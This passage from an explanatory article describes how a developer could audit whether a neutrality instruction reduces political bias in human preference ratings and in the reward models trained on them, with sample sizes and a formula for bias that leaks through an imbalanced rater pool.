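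Such a reward can also limit what a model learns from biased ratings. When Gaebler and colleagues used preference labels with a built-in gender bias, criteria-based reward models copied much less of the bias than ordinary ones, which largely reproduced it. The experiment didn't test political bias. With politically slanted labels, the fitted weights on liberal and conservative argument could pick up the slant, and the developer would have to notice and reset them. A company could use the same weights to add a lean as easily as to remove one. The weights also depend on the AI model's scores, so a model that scored anti-abortion arguments as neutral would mislead the developer about what the reward favoured.

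### A check a developer could run

A developer can test its own neutrality instruction to find out whether any of this is necessary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework for auditing stress among raters is a useful starting point, though they have not yet tried it on real data. Auditing for politics poses the same difficulty as auditing for stress, because preference datasets usually contain little information about the raters.

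The developer should give each rater a stable code number, record the time of every rating, and ask raters for their party and their positions on the issues in the test. It is better to ask raters these questions well before or after the rating work, so that the questions don't put them in a partisan frame of mind. Raters also need a credible promise that their answers won't affect their pay or their next contract.

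Next, the developer mixes matched political pairs into the raters' ordinary work without marking them. Some pairs should be mirrored, and a few should be everyday texts, such as cover letters, where there is the least evidence. As in the four-group experiment described earlier, the developer gives the neutrality instruction to a random half of the raters on each political side.

The developer can estimate the gap with a model like the one Li and Bakker used to analyze Community Notes. Their model included a term for each rater, a term for each note, and an interaction between the rater's viewpoint and whether AI had written the note. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI-written notes scored about 0.10 higher than human ones among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. In the developer's version, the outcome is whether the rater chose the left-leaning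 answer, and the interaction between the rater's side and the instruction measures how many points the instruction narrowed the gap by.

The developer would need about 760 independent ratings in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 points to 10. If each rater judged 20 pairs and ρ were 0.02, it would need about 1,050 ratings per group, or 53 raters. This part is cheap, since Jakobsen and colleagues spent about $2,200 on both of their experiments.

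Raters may follow the instruction carefully for an hour and then forget it, so the developer should also compare the gap early and late in a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts when a company changes its guidelines, its contractor or the model that writes the answers. Election campaigns are another obvious time to check.

The developer then trains one reward model on the uninstructed raters' choices, another on the instructed raters' choices, and a third on the instructed choices with the two sides weighted equally. It compares their score gaps on the same matched statements. The leak that comes from the pool's imbalance is

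$$\text{leak} = S_{\text{instructed}} - S_{\text{instructed, balanced}}$$

Suppose the three score gaps are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.22. The instruction removed 0.10, and 0.08 leaked through. The remaining 0.22 would come mostly from causes other than the raters' politics, and no neutrality instruction would remove it. (These figures are invented.)

Companies often test a reward model by checking how well it predicts ratings held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that this wouldn't detect a political lean if the held-back ratings come from the same pool, because a model that has learned the pool's lean will predict them well. The test needs the matched statements, or ratings from a separate, politically balanced group.

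The training data is the expensive part. A few thousand seeded comparisons can measure a rating gap but may hardly change a reward model, as the experiment with Llama and Gemma suggests. So the developer would have to vary the instruction across its ordinary rating work, collecting half the data without it for a while. It could still use that half later, with the two sides weighted equally.
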